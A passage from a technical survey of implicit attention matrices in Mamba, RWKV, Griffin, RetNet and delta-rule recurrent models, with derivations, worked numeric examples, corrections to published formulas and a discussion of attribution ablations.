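Other masks allow fast computation without giving a recurrence of fixed size. One example is a mask with an arbitrary learned number for each distance $i-j$, which fast convolution methods can apply. Dao and Gu prove that if a structured masked attention can run token by token with bounded memory, its mask must be semiseparable, though not necessarily of rank 1. *Mamba-3* (2026) is still an instance of the duality, although it multiplies the decay mask by a second matrix with two bands of non-zero entries. It uses this second matrix because each step writes a mixture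 of the current input and the previous one.

The original linear attention had a denominator that made each row sum to one, but Mamba-2 drops it. Dao and Gu tried restoring it, and also tried several functions for queries and keys meant to imitate softmax, but found that none of these changes improved results enough to adopt.

### Models with several decay rates

In Mamba-1 the $N$ coordinates of a channel decay at different rates, so no single number comes out of the product. Each coordinate separately has the right form, however, and the channel's matrix is their sum:

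$$\alpha=\sum_{m=1}^{N}L^{(m)}\circ\big(c^{(m)}b^{(m)\top}\big).$$

Here $L^{(m)}$ is the mask built from the decays of coordinate $m$, and $c^{(m)}$ and $b^{(m)}$ list the $m$-th entries of $C$ and $B$ for all tokens. A layer with 5,120 channels and a state size of 16 has 81,920 masks. Dao and Gu's duality relates a single mask to a single decay per step, so it does not turn a Mamba-1 channel into one masked attention layer.

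Hu and colleagues set out this sum formally and then ask when it collapses into a single term. If no decay is ever zero, it always does. Let $p^{(m)}_t$ be the product of coordinate $m$'s decays from the first token to token $t$. The decay from token $j$ to token $i$ is then $p^{(m)}_i/p^{(m)}_j$, and its two halves can go into the query and the key:

$$C'_i[m]=C_i[m]\,p^{(m)}_i,\qquad B'_j[m]=\frac{B_j[m]}{p^{(m)}_j},\qquad \alpha_{ij}=C'_iB'_j\ \text{ for } j\le i .$$

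(The paper's formulas swap $b$ and $c$ relative to its definition of the matrix.) The remaining mask is a triangle of ones. Mamba's decays are exponentials and therefore never zero, so in exact arithmetic every Mamba-1 channel is linear attention with its own $N$-dimensional queries and keys. In floating point the rewriting soon breaks down, because it divides by the same running products that can underflow after about 65 tokens.

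Hu and colleagues prove an exact condition for recurrences whose decays may be zero. A model with state size $N$ equals one masked attention layer with a 1-semiseparable mask and $N$-dimensional queries and keys if and only if all the non-zero entries of its matrix lie in square blocks along the diagonal and each block has at most $N$ new columns. A column is new if its part from the diagonal down is not a linear combination of the same rows of earlier columns.

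One of their counterexamples, cut to four tokens, is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0\\1&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Every token outputs itself, and the last one also adds the first. A recurrence can do this with a state of two numbers, where one stores the first token and the other is overwritten at every step. But the matrix has three new columns, and its corner entry forces all four tokens into one block, so no masked attention with queries and keys of two numbers can match it. A single mask has to let token 1 through to token 4, so none of its decays can be zero. The query-key scores must therefore produce all the other zeros below the diagonal, and two numbers per token are too few for that. With $T$ tokens, the matrix has $T-1$ new columns, while the recurrence still needs only two numbers.

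The counterexample depends on a decay of exactly zero. If the second number decayed by a factor of 0.001 instead, the rewriting above would apply, but the keys would grow a thousandfold at every token. For real Mamba layers, the theorem therefore matters mainly because the numbers in the rewriting can become very large.

A preprint by Rochau (2026), *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models*, extends the account to models that do not look diagonal. Rochau shows that one fixed change of coordinates makes a recurrence diagonal for every input if and only if its transition matrices $A_t$ are all diagonalizable and commute with each other. Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Mamba-3 meet this condition (Mamba-3 with complex numbers), while RWKV-7 and the delta-rule models generally do not.

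### Why softmax attention is not included

The duality does not cover softmax attention, the kind used in ordinary transformers. The weight $\exp(q\cdot k)$ can be written as a dot product only if each query and key is first expanded into an infinite list of numbers. *Understanding the differences in Foundation Models* (2024) concludes that softmax attention, written as a recurrence in this way, needs an infinite state.

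Hu and colleagues use a small example to show that no recurrence with a fixed state size can reproduce softmax attention for texts of every length. Let the queries and the keys both be the single numbers $1, 2, \dots, T$, so that the score of tokens $i$ and $j$ is $i\times j$. The score matrix has rank 1, because every row is a multiple of the first. After the exponential, row $i$ contains successive powers of $e^i$. Rows made of successive powers of different positive numbers are independent, and so are the corresponding rows of every square block. Dividing each row by its sum doesn't change that. The lower-left quarter of the matrix therefore has rank $T/2$, and a recurrence that reproduced it would need a state at least that large.

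It is less clear how much this matters for trained transformers. *Paying Attention to Facts* (2025) also proves that softmax can turn a low-rank table into one of full rank, but points to evidence that it does not raise the rank much for matrices that occur in practice. *Free Energy Mixer* (2026) proves that if the scores stay within fixed bounds, a linear recurrence with a finite state can approximate a softmax head to any chosen accuracy. Such an approximation may be useful even though it is not exact. The construction uses products of the entries of a query or key as features, and the number of products grows quickly with their degree. A key with 64 entries has 2,145 such products up to degree two, counting the constant, and 814,385 up to degree four.

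### An identity of functions and a claim about explanation

The duality establishes that two procedures give the same outputs, but not that the queries and keys behind the matrix explain those outputs. The rewriting with $C'$ and $B'$ shows one reason why it does not.

In the three-token example, the running products of the decays are 1, 0.5 and 0.4. Multiplying each token's query by its running product and dividing its key by the same number gives the following.

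| Token | Query $C$ | Key $B$ | Query $C'$ | Key $B'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 2) |
| 3 | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | (0.4, −0.4) | (2.5, 2.5) |

Both versions produce the same matrix and outputs. In the first, token 3 matches tokens 1 and 2 equally strongly, with scores of 1 and −1, but the decay weakens token 1 more. In the second, there is no decay, and token 3 matches token 2 twice as strongly as token 1, with scores of 0.4 for token 1 and −0.8 for token 2. Token 1's small weight can therefore be read as forgetting in the first version or as a poor match in the second.

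This affects a result from the unrolled scan, where Jiang and colleagues found that the query-key match without the decay was a better guide than the exact weight to which video tokens a model could discard. In the version with $C'$ and $B'$, the match is the exact weight, so the two guides would be identical. Their finding is about Mamba's own way of dividing the weight into parts. Even there, the match is not fully separate from the decay, because their match score includes the step size, which also sets the decay.

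One reason to prefer Mamba's own division is that its queries and keys depend only on the current token and the few before it that the convolution covers. Rochau proves that any recurrence with invertible transitions can be rewritten without decay, but the new queries and keys may depend on everything since the start of the text. For example, $B'_3$ is large because of the decays at tokens 2 and 3, not because of anything in token 3's original key. This is a good argument for reading $C$ and $B$ rather than $C'$ and $B'$, but it depends on how the model computes its parameters. The equality of the two functions doesn't favor either choice.

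The quadratic and linear forms also respond differently to interventions. Setting token 1's weight in row 3 of the matrix to zero changes only the output at token 3. In the recurrence, removing token 1's contribution from the state before step 3 changes the output at token 3 and can change every later output. The edited matrix may no longer correspond to a state space model with state size $N$, since changing a single entry can raise the rank of a block above $N$. The duality guarantees that the two forms agree only when neither is edited, so an experiment that cuts a connection has to specify which form it edits.

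## Adding the convolution, gate and normalisation to the matrix

The scan-only matrix $\alpha$ describes the recurrence exactly but omits the steps before and after it. In a Mamba-1 block, a short convolution mixes each token with its neighbours before the scan, and a gate rescales the result afterwards. Mamba's code uses a convolution of width 4 by default, so column 5 of $\alpha$ refers to a blend of tokens 2 to 5. Zimerman and colleagues extend the matrix to include the convolution and gate.

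### One token at two scan positions

In the three-token example, the scan inputs were 2, 1 and 3. Suppose they come from a convolution of width 2 that adds half of the previous token's value to the current one, and leave out the activation for now. The tokens' own values must then be 2, 0 and 3:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.5&1&0\\0&0.5&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\\3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\\3\end{pmatrix}.$$

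Token 2 has a value of zero in this channel, and the 1 at scan position 2 is half of token 1's value. Token 1 therefore enters the scan twice, with weight 1 at position 1 and weight 0.5 at position 2.

Row 3 of $\alpha$ is (0.4, −0.8, 0), so position 1 contributes 0.8 to the output and position 2 contributes −0.8. Someone who took positions for tokens would conclude that tokens 1 and 2 push the output in opposite directions, but both contributions come from token 1. Multiplying $\alpha$ by the convolution matrix $M$ puts them in the same column:

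$$\alpha M=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\1&1&0\\0&-0.8&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Token 1's weight in row 3 is now $0.4\times1-0.8\times0.5=0$. With the gates held fixed, setting token 1's value to zero leaves the output at token 3 unchanged. Setting the scan input at position 1 to zero would change that output to −0.8.

Mixing between neighbouring tokens can also matter to how a trained model solves a task. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) studies associative recall, in which a model sees key-value pairs and must return the value for a given key. Using causal interventions, it finds that Mamba solves the task by induction, which means finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and retrieving what came next. It also finds that the short convolutions, not the state space model, implement this induction. A scan-only matrix therefore omits the component that performs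 induction.

### Deriving the whole-block matrix

Let $u$ hold one channel's values after the input projection, one for each token. The rest of the block up to the output projection is then four steps:

$$v=Mu,\qquad x=Zv,\qquad y=\alpha x,\qquad o=W'y .$$

The convolution has a filter $f_0,\dots,f_{K-1}$ of width $K$. $M$ contains shifted copies of this filter, so $M_{kj}=f_{k-j}$ when $k-j$ is between 0 and $K-1$, and all other entries are zero. The non-zero entries form a band along the diagonal.

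Since $\mathrm{SiLU}(v)=v\,\sigma(v)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $Z$ is a diagonal matrix with entries $\sigma(v_k)$. $W'$ is also diagonal, and its entries are the gate values $g_i=\mathrm{SiLU}(z_i)$. Substituting each step into the next gives the whole-block matrix:

$$o=Hu,\qquad H=W'\alpha ZM,\qquad H_{ij}=g_i\sum_{s=0}^{K-1}\alpha_{i,j+s}\;\sigma(v_{j+s})\;f_s .$$

The sum runs over the scan positions that token $j$ reaches through the convolution. Terms with $j+s>i$ are zero, because $\alpha$ is lower-triangular.

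In the example, $v$ is (2, 1, 3), and the logistic function maps these values to 0.88, 0.73 and 0.95. If $\alpha$ stays the same, token 1's weight in row 3 becomes $0.4\times0.88-0.4\times0.73\approx0.06$, so its two contributions no longer cancel exactly. A gate of 0.5 at token 3 would halve that weight to 0.03.

Within one channel, the gate rescales a whole row of $\alpha$, so it cannot change which token has the largest absolute weight. It can reverse the sign of the row, since SiLU goes down to about −0.28. The gate matters more when a method averages the matrices over channels. A channel with a gate of 2 then counts twenty times as much as a channel with a gate of 0.1, and the two channels may put their weight on different tokens.

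$H$ also has a slightly looser rank limit than $\alpha$. Besides the $N$ numbers of the state, the last $K-1$ inputs can carry information forward because the convolution still uses them, so the rank of each block on or below the diagonal is at most $N+K-1$. For a state size of 16 and a convolution of width 4, the limit is 19 instead of 16.

### What the factors hold fixed

Multiplying $H$ by $u$ gives the gated output, apart from a few terms that the formula leaves out. But like $\alpha$, $H$ fixes every input-dependent quantity at its value for this input.

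| Factor | Effect on the matrix | Held at its observed value | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| $M$ | Mixes neighbouring columns | Nothing, since the filter is learned | The convolution's bias |
| $Z$ | Scales columns | The logistic factor at each token | Changes in that factor |
| $\alpha$ | Mixes tokens | $\Delta$, $B$ and $C$ | The learned shortcut around the scan |
| $W'$ | Scales rows | The gate at each token | Credit for the gate's own inputs |

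Freezing the logistic factor reproduces SiLU's value but not its slope. At $v=-2$, the frozen factor is 0.12, so $H$ implies that a small increase in $v$ raises the result. SiLU's slope there is actually about −0.09, so the result falls. $H$ therefore splits up the model's output, but may give the wrong sign for the effect of a small change in the input.

*MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) handles the activation and the scan in the same way, but for a different reason. It adapts layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes an output score backwards through a network and aims to keep the total credit the same at every layer. Multiplying each input by its gradient fails to preserve this total at SiLU, because the gradient includes an extra term for the change in the logistic factor. MambaLRP removes this term by treating the factor as a constant. It also treats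 the parameters of the scan as constants, which amounts to replacing the selective recurrence with an ordinary one for that input.

They make a different choice for the gate. Suppose the scan's output is 3 and the gate is 2, so the product is 6. Multiplying inputs by gradients assigns 6 to each factor, for a total of 12. Freezing the gate, as $H$ does, assigns all 6 to the scan. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues instead assign 3 to each factor, and report that this worked better in their experiments than freezing one of them. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026), which compares explanations of image models with human gaze, treats the gate as a constant multiplier. The choice matters most when a token acts mainly by opening or closing the gate, because $H$ gives it no credit for that.

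The missing bias is easier to deal with. If the convolution adds a bias $b$ at every token, the gated output is $Hu$ plus $W'\alpha Z$ times a vector whose entries are all $b$. This extra term does not belong to any token, so it can go in a separate column. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that their credit scores still did not add up exactly to the model's output, and attributed the remainder to biases in the linear and convolution layers. The other missing term, the shortcut, goes on the diagonal of $\alpha$ as before. With both corrections, $H$ should reproduce the gated output up to rounding, so comparing the two is a useful check on the code.

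Zimerman and colleagues also leave out the input and output projections, because these act on each token separately. $H$ therefore describes the block's inner channels, not the coordinates of the residual stream. Each inner channel is a mixture of all the coordinates of the token vector, and the output projection mixes the channels again. For token vectors of width $d$, keeping the projections would require a $d\times d$ matrix for every pair of tokens instead of one number per channel. Without them, a large entry in $H$ may belong to a channel that has little weight in the output projection.

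### The normalisation factor in Mamba-2

For Mamba-2's normalisation step, which follows the gate, Zimerman and colleagues add a diagonal matrix $\mathbb N$:

$$H=\mathbb N\,W'\alpha ZM .$$

At each token, the normalisation layer divides the values in a group of channels by a measure of their overall size. In the matrix for one channel, the factor $\mathbb N$ contains the reciprocal of each token's divisor, so it scales rows just as the gate does. Normalisation layers usually also multiply each channel by a learned weight, which belongs in $\mathbb N$ too.

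The printed formula needs a correction. The paper calls the layer an RMS norm, which divides by the root mean square of the values, but its formula first subtracts their mean, so it divides by the standard deviation instead. For the values 1 and 3, the root mean square is about 2.24 and the standard deviation is 1. Using the printed formula would make this row of the matrix more than twice as large as it should be.

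Zimerman and colleagues compare this row scaling to the role of softmax in a transformer. The comparison is loose, because Mamba-2's divisor depends on the outputs of other channels and the rows of $H$ can still sum to any value. Freezing the divisor also hides a dependence between channels, because a token that greatly increases one channel's output shrinks the others in its group.

The list of factors is specific to each architecture, and the same approach gives different products for RWKV and Griffin. *Mamba-3* drops the short convolution and its activation, and its pure (non-hybrid) models also drop the normalisation after the gate. That leaves $H=W'\alpha$. Its recurrence still mixes each input with the previous one. Leaving aside the model's complex-valued rotation, the weight of an earlier token $j<i$ is

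$$\alpha_{ij}=(a_i\cdots a_{j+1})\;C_i\hat B_j\;\big(\lambda_j\Delta_j+(1-\lambda_{j+1})\Delta_{j+1}\big),$$

where $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes at each token. Token $j$ again enters at two steps, but always with its own key $\hat B_j$. In Mamba-1, the part of token $j$'s value that arrives at the next position enters the state with the next position's key.

### The ablation on object outlines

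To see how much each component matters, Zimerman and colleagues removed factors from the matrix and scored the resulting maps. They left the model, the small version of Vision Mamba, unchanged. They tested the maps on ImageNet-Segmentation, a set of photographs with the true outline of the object. Pixel accuracy is the percentage of pixels that a map correctly marks as object or background. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) divides the overlap between the marked and true regions by the area they cover together, and averages the result.

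| Version | Implied matrix | Pixel accuracy (%) | mIoU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | $W'\alpha ZM$ | 79.60 | 62.51 |
| Without SiLU | $W'\alpha M$ | 79.32 | 62.41 |
| Without the gate | $\alpha ZM$ | 75.11 | 55.78 |
| Scan only | $\alpha$ | 72.39 | 53.19 |
| Without the convolution | $W'\alpha Z$ | 70.01 | 50.64 |
| Without the scan | $W'ZM$ | 42.99 | 26.01 |

Zimerman and colleagues conclude that the scan, convolution and gate are all "crucial for high performance and reliable representation", while the activation matters little. The table supports the claim about performance. It also shows that the components' effects are not additive. Adding the gate to a matrix that already has the convolution and activation raises pixel accuracy by 4.49 points, but adding the gate and activation to the bare scan lowers it by 2.38 points.

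This drop is evidence against treating a higher score as a sign of a more accurate matrix. $W'\alpha Z$ describes every step from the convolution's output to the gated output, whereas $\alpha$ describes only the scan. Both are exact for the steps they cover, yet $W'\alpha Z$ scores lower on both measures. If the score measured accuracy, leaving out a gate that the model applies would make the description more accurate.

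The size of the drop is uncertain. The same paper's main comparison lists 74.72% pixel accuracy and 54.24% mIoU for Ali and colleagues' scan-only method on this model and dataset. The scan-only row of the ablation is lower, and the paper does not explain why. The difference in pixel accuracy is 2.33 points, almost as large as the drop itself, but using the higher scan-only figures would make the drop larger.

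A plausible explanation is that smooth maps score higher on this test. Objects usually cover connected regions, so spreading weight to neighbouring patches can improve the overlap whether or not the model used those patches. Zimerman and colleagues note that the convolution smooths the matrix, and suggest that gating helps a model capture sparse features. If the gate makes the map patchier, it could lower the score, and the convolution could raise it again by filling in the gaps. To test this, one could blur the scan-only map with an arbitrary filter of the same width and see how much of the improvement remains, but the paper doesn't include this control.

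The maps also depend on more than the matrix. The full version's scores match those of the paper's attribution method. Following Ali and colleagues, that method averages the matrices over channels, multiplies them by gradients for the predicted class and discards negative values. A change to the matrix can therefore improve the final map by working better with these later steps.

Comparisons with other methods also depend on the test. Zimerman and colleagues report 71.19% pixel accuracy and 49.98% mIoU for the method of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, below even the scan-only maps. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues report that their method far outperforms several others, including Ali and colleagues'. Each group's comparison favoured its own method. Masking the input gives stronger evidence for $H$ over $\alpha$, because the score depends on the model's behaviour rather than on a human outline.

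### Choosing between the two matrices

The matrix $\alpha$ is a better choice than $H$ for questions about the recurrence, such as how long a channel retains information or whether a large step size has erased earlier content. Each entry of $\alpha$ combines one query and one key with the decays between them. An entry of $H$ adds up several such terms, so a small value may come from forgetting, a poor match between query and key, a nearly closed gate or cancellation between neighbouring positions. $\alpha$ is also the right matrix for checking an implementation of the scan.

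$H$ is better than $\alpha$ for finding which tokens affected the block's output, because its columns correspond to tokens. This matters even more for methods that chain layers, such as attention rollout, because they assume that column $j$ of one layer's matrix and row $j$ of the previous layer's matrix refer to the same token. With $\alpha$ and a convolution of width 4, the column can be off by up to three tokens. Over the 64 layers of Mamba-2.8B, these shifts could add up to 192 tokens, although the actual error is probably much smaller because the filter may put most of its weight on the current token.

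Computing $H$ takes little more computation and memory than computing $\alpha$. The program also has to record the convolution's output and the gate values, and each entry of $H$ combines at most $K$ entries of $\alpha$. The program can compute a row of $H$ from the same row of $\alpha$, without storing the full matrix.

$H$ is also better for comparing or changing whole blocks. *Differential Mamba* (2025) adapts a design to Mamba that cancels noise by subtracting one copy's output from another's. It cites the whole-block view as the reason for applying the subtraction to the entire Mamba block.

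Neither matrix is enough to explain associative recall. To return the right value, the model has to store each value so that a later occurrence of its key retrieves it. In Mamba-1, the convolution can do this by mixing the key into the value's position, where the key helps determine $B$. $H$ includes the key content that passes through the convolution, but it holds $B$ fixed, so it leaves out the key's effect on where the state stores the value. Detecting that effect requires changing the key and rerunning the model so that it recomputes $B$.

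## Matrices for RWKV, Griffin and delta-rule models

Mamba is one of many models whose state update is linear in the state. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, describe a general class of them. In the notation used for linear attention, each has a state $S_t$ with one column per value channel, and computes

$$S_t=A_tS_{t-1}+k_tv_t^{\top},\qquad y_t^{\top}=q_t^{\top}S_t .$$

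Unrolling this as before gives the weight of token $j$ in the output at token $i$:

$$\alpha_{ij}=q_i^{\top}A_i\cdots A_{j+1}k_j .$$

The models differ mainly in the transition matrix $A_t$ and in how they compute queries and keys. Zimerman and colleagues use the same procedure for Mamba, Griffin and RWKV, and it works for the others too:

1. Write down the state update and check that it is linear in the state.
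2. Unroll the update into a matrix $\alpha$.
3. Fold in the gates, short filters and normalisation as extra factors, as in Mamba's whole-block matrix.

If $A_t$ is diagonal with entries $a_t[m]$, the second step always gives the formula that Chou, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *MetaLA*, use to compare such models:

$$\alpha_{ij}=\sum_m q_i[m]\,\big(a_i[m]\cdots a_{j+1}[m]\big)\,k_j[m] .$$

In some models every query is simply 1.

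### RWKV-4

RWKV is a family of recurrent language models, and its fourth version keeps two running sums in each channel. One sums the weighted values and the other sums the weights. With a learned decay rate $w$ and a single-number key $k_t$ and value $v_t$, they are

$$n_t=e^{-w}n_{t-1}+e^{k_t}v_t,\qquad d_t=e^{-w}d_{t-1}+e^{k_t}.$$

The layer divides the first sum by the second, after adding the current token to both with a learned bonus $u$:

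$$y_i=\frac{n_{i-1}+e^{u+k_i}v_i}{d_{i-1}+e^{u+k_i}} .$$

The denominator contains no values, so for fixed keys the output is still a weighted sum of the values. The weights are

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{-(i-1-j)w+k_j}}{Z_i}\ \text{ for } j<i,\qquad \alpha_{ii}=\frac{e^{u+k_i}}{Z_i},$$

$$Z_i=\sum_{m<i}e^{-(i-1-m)w+k_m}+e^{u+k_i}.$$

Zimerman and colleagues mix the indices $i$ and $t$ in their printed version. If both stand for the receiving token, every term contains that token's key, so the keys cancel and the matrix is the same for every input. Code should use $k_j$ in the numerator and $k_m$ inside the sum.

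For example, let $e^{-w}=0.5$ and $e^u=2$, and let the three tokens have $e^{k}$ equal to 1, 4 and 1. In row 3, token 1 has decayed once, so its term is 0.5. Token 2 has not decayed, so its term is 4. The bonus doubles token 3's term from 1 to 2. Dividing each term by their sum, 6.5, gives weights of 0.08, 0.62 and 0.31.

These weights are positive and each row sums to one, as in softmax attention but not in Mamba. However, the ratio of the weights of two tokens $j$ and $m$ is $e^{k_j-k_m+(j-m)w}$ for every later token $i$, as in any recurrence with a state size of one, where this ratio does not depend on $i$. RWKV-4 has neither a query nor an input-dependent decay, and Chou and colleagues argue that a linear model needs both to approximate softmax attention maps.

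RWKV's counterpart to a query, the receptance $r_i$, acts only as a gate in this version. The layer multiplies the output by $\sigma(r_i)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, so the gated matrix is $\mathrm{diag}(\sigma(r))\,\alpha$. Its weights stay positive, but row $i$ now sums to $\sigma(r_i)$. In heat maps of a 430-million-parameter RWKV model, Zimerman and colleagues saw distinct horizontal tiles, while Mamba's maps looked more continuous. Scaling whole rows might produce these tiles, but they did not test this.

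RWKV's short filter is the token shift, which mixes each token vector with the previous one before computing the receptance, key and value. The formula already includes the shift in the receptance and key, because it uses the ones computed from the mixed vectors. For simplicity, Zimerman and colleagues ignore the shift in the values and treat $v_j$ as depending on token $j$ alone.

This can make a large difference. If each value in the example were half the current token and half the previous one, token 1's weight in row 3 would rise from 0.08 to about 0.35 (half of 0.08 plus half of 0.62). Multiplying by a band matrix, as for Mamba's convolution, accounts for this mixing exactly only if all channels mix in the same proportion. RWKV learns a separate proportion for each channel and applies it before the value projection, so a token's direct and shifted contributions can point in different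 directions. One can compute and add the two vectors, but a single weight per pair of tokens no longer describes the result.

### RWKV-5 and RWKV-6

The next two versions have quite different matrices. As Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution*, set out, RWKV-5 replaces the two sums with a matrix-valued state and gives each key coordinate a fixed decay. RWKV-6 computes the decays $w_t$ from the input. For an earlier token $j<i$, the RWKV-6 weight is

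$$\alpha_{ij}=\sum_m r_i[m]\,\big(w_{i-1}[m]\cdots w_{j+1}[m]\big)\,k_j[m] .$$

The product stops at $i-1$ because the layer reads the state before updating it, then adds the current token with a separate bonus. The receptance now acts as a query, so different tokens can attend to different parts of the text. Without the exponential and the denominator, the weights can be negative and the rows can sum to any value. Results about RWKV-4's maps therefore do not apply to the later versions.

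### Griffin, HGRN and RetNet

Griffin alternates recurrent blocks with local softmax attention. Its recurrence, the RG-LRU, keeps one number per channel:

$$h_t=a_th_{t-1}+\sqrt{1-a_t^2}\;g_tx_t .$$

The input gate $g_t$ is a logistic function of the current input. The decay is $a_t=a^{c\,r_t}$, where $a$ is a learned number between 0 and 1, $c$ is a constant and $r_t$ is a second logistic gate. Unrolling gives

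$$\alpha_{ij}=\big(a_i\cdots a_{j+1}\big)\sqrt{1-a_j^2}\;g_j .$$

These weights are positive too, but their rows do not sum to one. With a decay of 0.9, each step keeps 90% of the old state and adds about 44% of the gated input. If the decay stays at 0.9 and the input gate stays fully open, the row sums approach 4.4. Because of the square root, the squares of the weights in each row always sum to less than one.

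The whole-block matrix that Zimerman and colleagues derive for Griffin has one factor fewer than Mamba's, because Griffin has no activation between the convolution and the recurrence. Griffin's gate uses the GeLU function, which can be slightly negative, like Mamba's SiLU. Griffin also has attention layers, so a map of the whole model has to include their softmax matrices.

HGRN has almost the same matrix. It computes separate forget and input gates, $f_t$ and $g_t$, from the input, and its weights are $\alpha_{ij}=f_i\cdots f_{j+1}\,g_j$. Its activation and output gate become diagonal matrices.

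RetNet's decay is fixed, with $\alpha_{ij}=\gamma^{\,i-j}\,q_i\cdot k_j$. Head $h$ uses $\gamma=1-2^{-5-h}$, so a token's contribution in head 1 decays by half in about 44 tokens, and this half-life roughly doubles with each further head. The scores $q_i\cdot k_j$ still depend on the text and can be negative. Zimerman and colleagues put RetNet's gate and normalisation statistics into one diagonal matrix.

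### How DeltaNet overwrites earlier tokens

All the transitions so far are diagonal, so a token between $j$ and $i$ can only shrink token $j$'s contribution coordinate by coordinate. This makes it hard to forget one item and keep the rest. A single decay per step, as in Mamba-2, weakens everything in the state equally. If two tokens have the same key, plain linear attention returns the sum of their values. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes this interference as the central failure mode of plain linear attention.

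DeltaNet, which Schlag and colleagues introduced in 2021, looks up the value stored under the current key and replaces it, partly or completely, with the new one. In the version of Yang, Wang and colleagues, queries and keys have length 1, and a number $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1 sets how much of the old value to replace:

$$S_t=(I-\beta_tk_tk_t^{\top})S_{t-1}+\beta_tk_tv_t^{\top}.$$

What a step writes depends on what the state already holds, but that dependence is linear, so the general procedure still applies:

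$$\alpha_{ij}=\beta_j\,q_i^{\top}(I-\beta_ik_ik_i^{\top})\cdots(I-\beta_{j+1}k_{j+1}k_{j+1}^{\top})\,k_j .$$

The paper's formula for a single entry omits $\beta_j$, although its recurrence and matrix version include it. With $\beta_j=0.5$, the printed formula gives twice the correct weight.

A two-token example shows the overwriting. Both $\beta$s are 1, and token 1 has the key $k_1=(1, 0)$. Token 2 removes the component of $k_1$ along its own key, $k_2$, which leaves $k_1-(k_1\cdot k_2)k_2$. A query then gives token 1 the following weights.

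| Key of token 2 | What remains of token 1's key | Token 1's weight for query (1, 0) | Token 1's weight for query (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.64, −0.48) | 0.64 | −0.48 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Plain linear attention would give token 1 weights of 1 and 0 in every row. In DeltaNet, a second token with the same key erases the first completely, while one with a perpendicular key leaves it unchanged. In the middle row, token 1 gets a weight of −0.48 for the query (0, 1), even though that query is perpendicular to its key. The second key is neither parallel nor perpendicular to the first, so erasing along it leaves a remainder with a component in the query's direction, which the original key did not have.

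The order of the tokens in between matters too. If tokens 2 and 3 have the keys (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), the query (0, 1) gives token 1 a weight of 0. Swapping the two keys changes the weight to −0.48. In Mamba, swapping the step sizes of two tokens in between would leave the weight unchanged, because the decays multiply to the same number in any order.

One row of the matrix is easy to compute backwards. Start with $r=q_i$ and repeat two operations for $j=i,\,i-1,\,\dots$:

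$$\alpha_{ij}=\beta_j\,k_j\cdot r,\qquad r\leftarrow r-\alpha_{ij}k_j .$$

Each token removes from the query some or all of the part that its key matches, and earlier tokens can match only the remainder. For the middle row and the query (0, 1), token 2 gets 0.8 and leaves (−0.48, 0.36), which gives token 1 its −0.48. Yang, Wang and colleagues construct the full matrix with a matrix inverse, which takes time that grows with the cube of the text length. They avoid it in training for that reason, but suggest that the matrix could be of interest for interpretability. The inverse isn't needed to get the matrix, because running the backward calculation for every row takes only quadratic time.

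Their faster training method has a matrix of plain query-key scores that is easy to mistake for the implicit attention matrix. The method applies these scores to "pseudo" values, each of which is $\beta_j$ times the difference between the new value and the one it replaces. In the same example, the scores are 0 for token 1 and 0.8 for token 2. But the pseudo value at position 2 is $v_2-0.6v_1$, so token 1 has an implicit attention weight of $0.8\times(-0.6)=-0.48$, which a heat map of the scores would show as 0.

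*On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (2026) describes a typical DeltaNet layer, which also applies short convolutions and SiLU to the queries, keys and values, and RMS normalisation to the output. The observed queries and keys already include the effect of their convolutions, so only the steps on the values and the output need extra factors. This gives $H=\mathbb N\alpha ZM$, which is Mamba-2's whole-block matrix without the gate.

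Even in a correct matrix, a token's weight does not reflect what the token erases. If token 2 has the same key as token 1 and a value of zero, it erases token 1's contribution and adds nothing of its own. Its weight multiplied by its value is zero, even though removing it could change the output a great deal.

### Gated DeltaNet, Kimi Linear and RWKV-7

DeltaNet removes one item at a time, so it cannot clear its state quickly when the subject changes. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, add a decay $a_t$ between 0 and 1:

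$$A_t=a_t\,(I-\beta_tk_tk_t^{\top}).$$

The matrix is therefore DeltaNet's matrix multiplied, entry by entry, by the decay mask of Mamba-2.

The decay helps in some retrieval tests and hurts in others. When 1.3-billion-parameter models had to find a pass-key in about 8,000 tokens, DeltaNet scored 98.8%, Gated DeltaNet 91.8% and Mamba-2 30.4%. When they had to find a number in about 4,000 tokens of a different text, Gated DeltaNet scored 92.2%, Mamba-2 56.2% and DeltaNet 18.6%.

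Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh also mention that $\beta_t$ may range up to 2, which helps a model track changing states. A token can then reverse an earlier contribution as well as erase it. With two equal keys and $\beta_2=1.5$, token 1's weight changes from 1 to −0.5.

Kimi Linear uses a recurrent layer called Kimi Delta Attention. According to *Dual DeltaNet* (2026), it extends Gated DeltaNet by giving each key coordinate its own decay:

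$$A_t=(I-\beta_tk_tk_t^{\top})\,\mathrm{diag}(a_t).$$

If all entries of $a_t$ are equal, this reduces to Gated DeltaNet. Otherwise the decay does not factor out of the product as a mask, and the matrix has to be built from the full transitions. A later model, Gated DeltaNet-2, also controls erasing and writing separately, whereas DeltaNet uses the same $\beta_t$ for both.

RWKV-7 makes a similar separation. In the notation above, its transition is

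$$A_t=\mathrm{diag}(w_t)-(a_t\circ\hat\kappa_t)\,\hat\kappa_t^{\top}.$$

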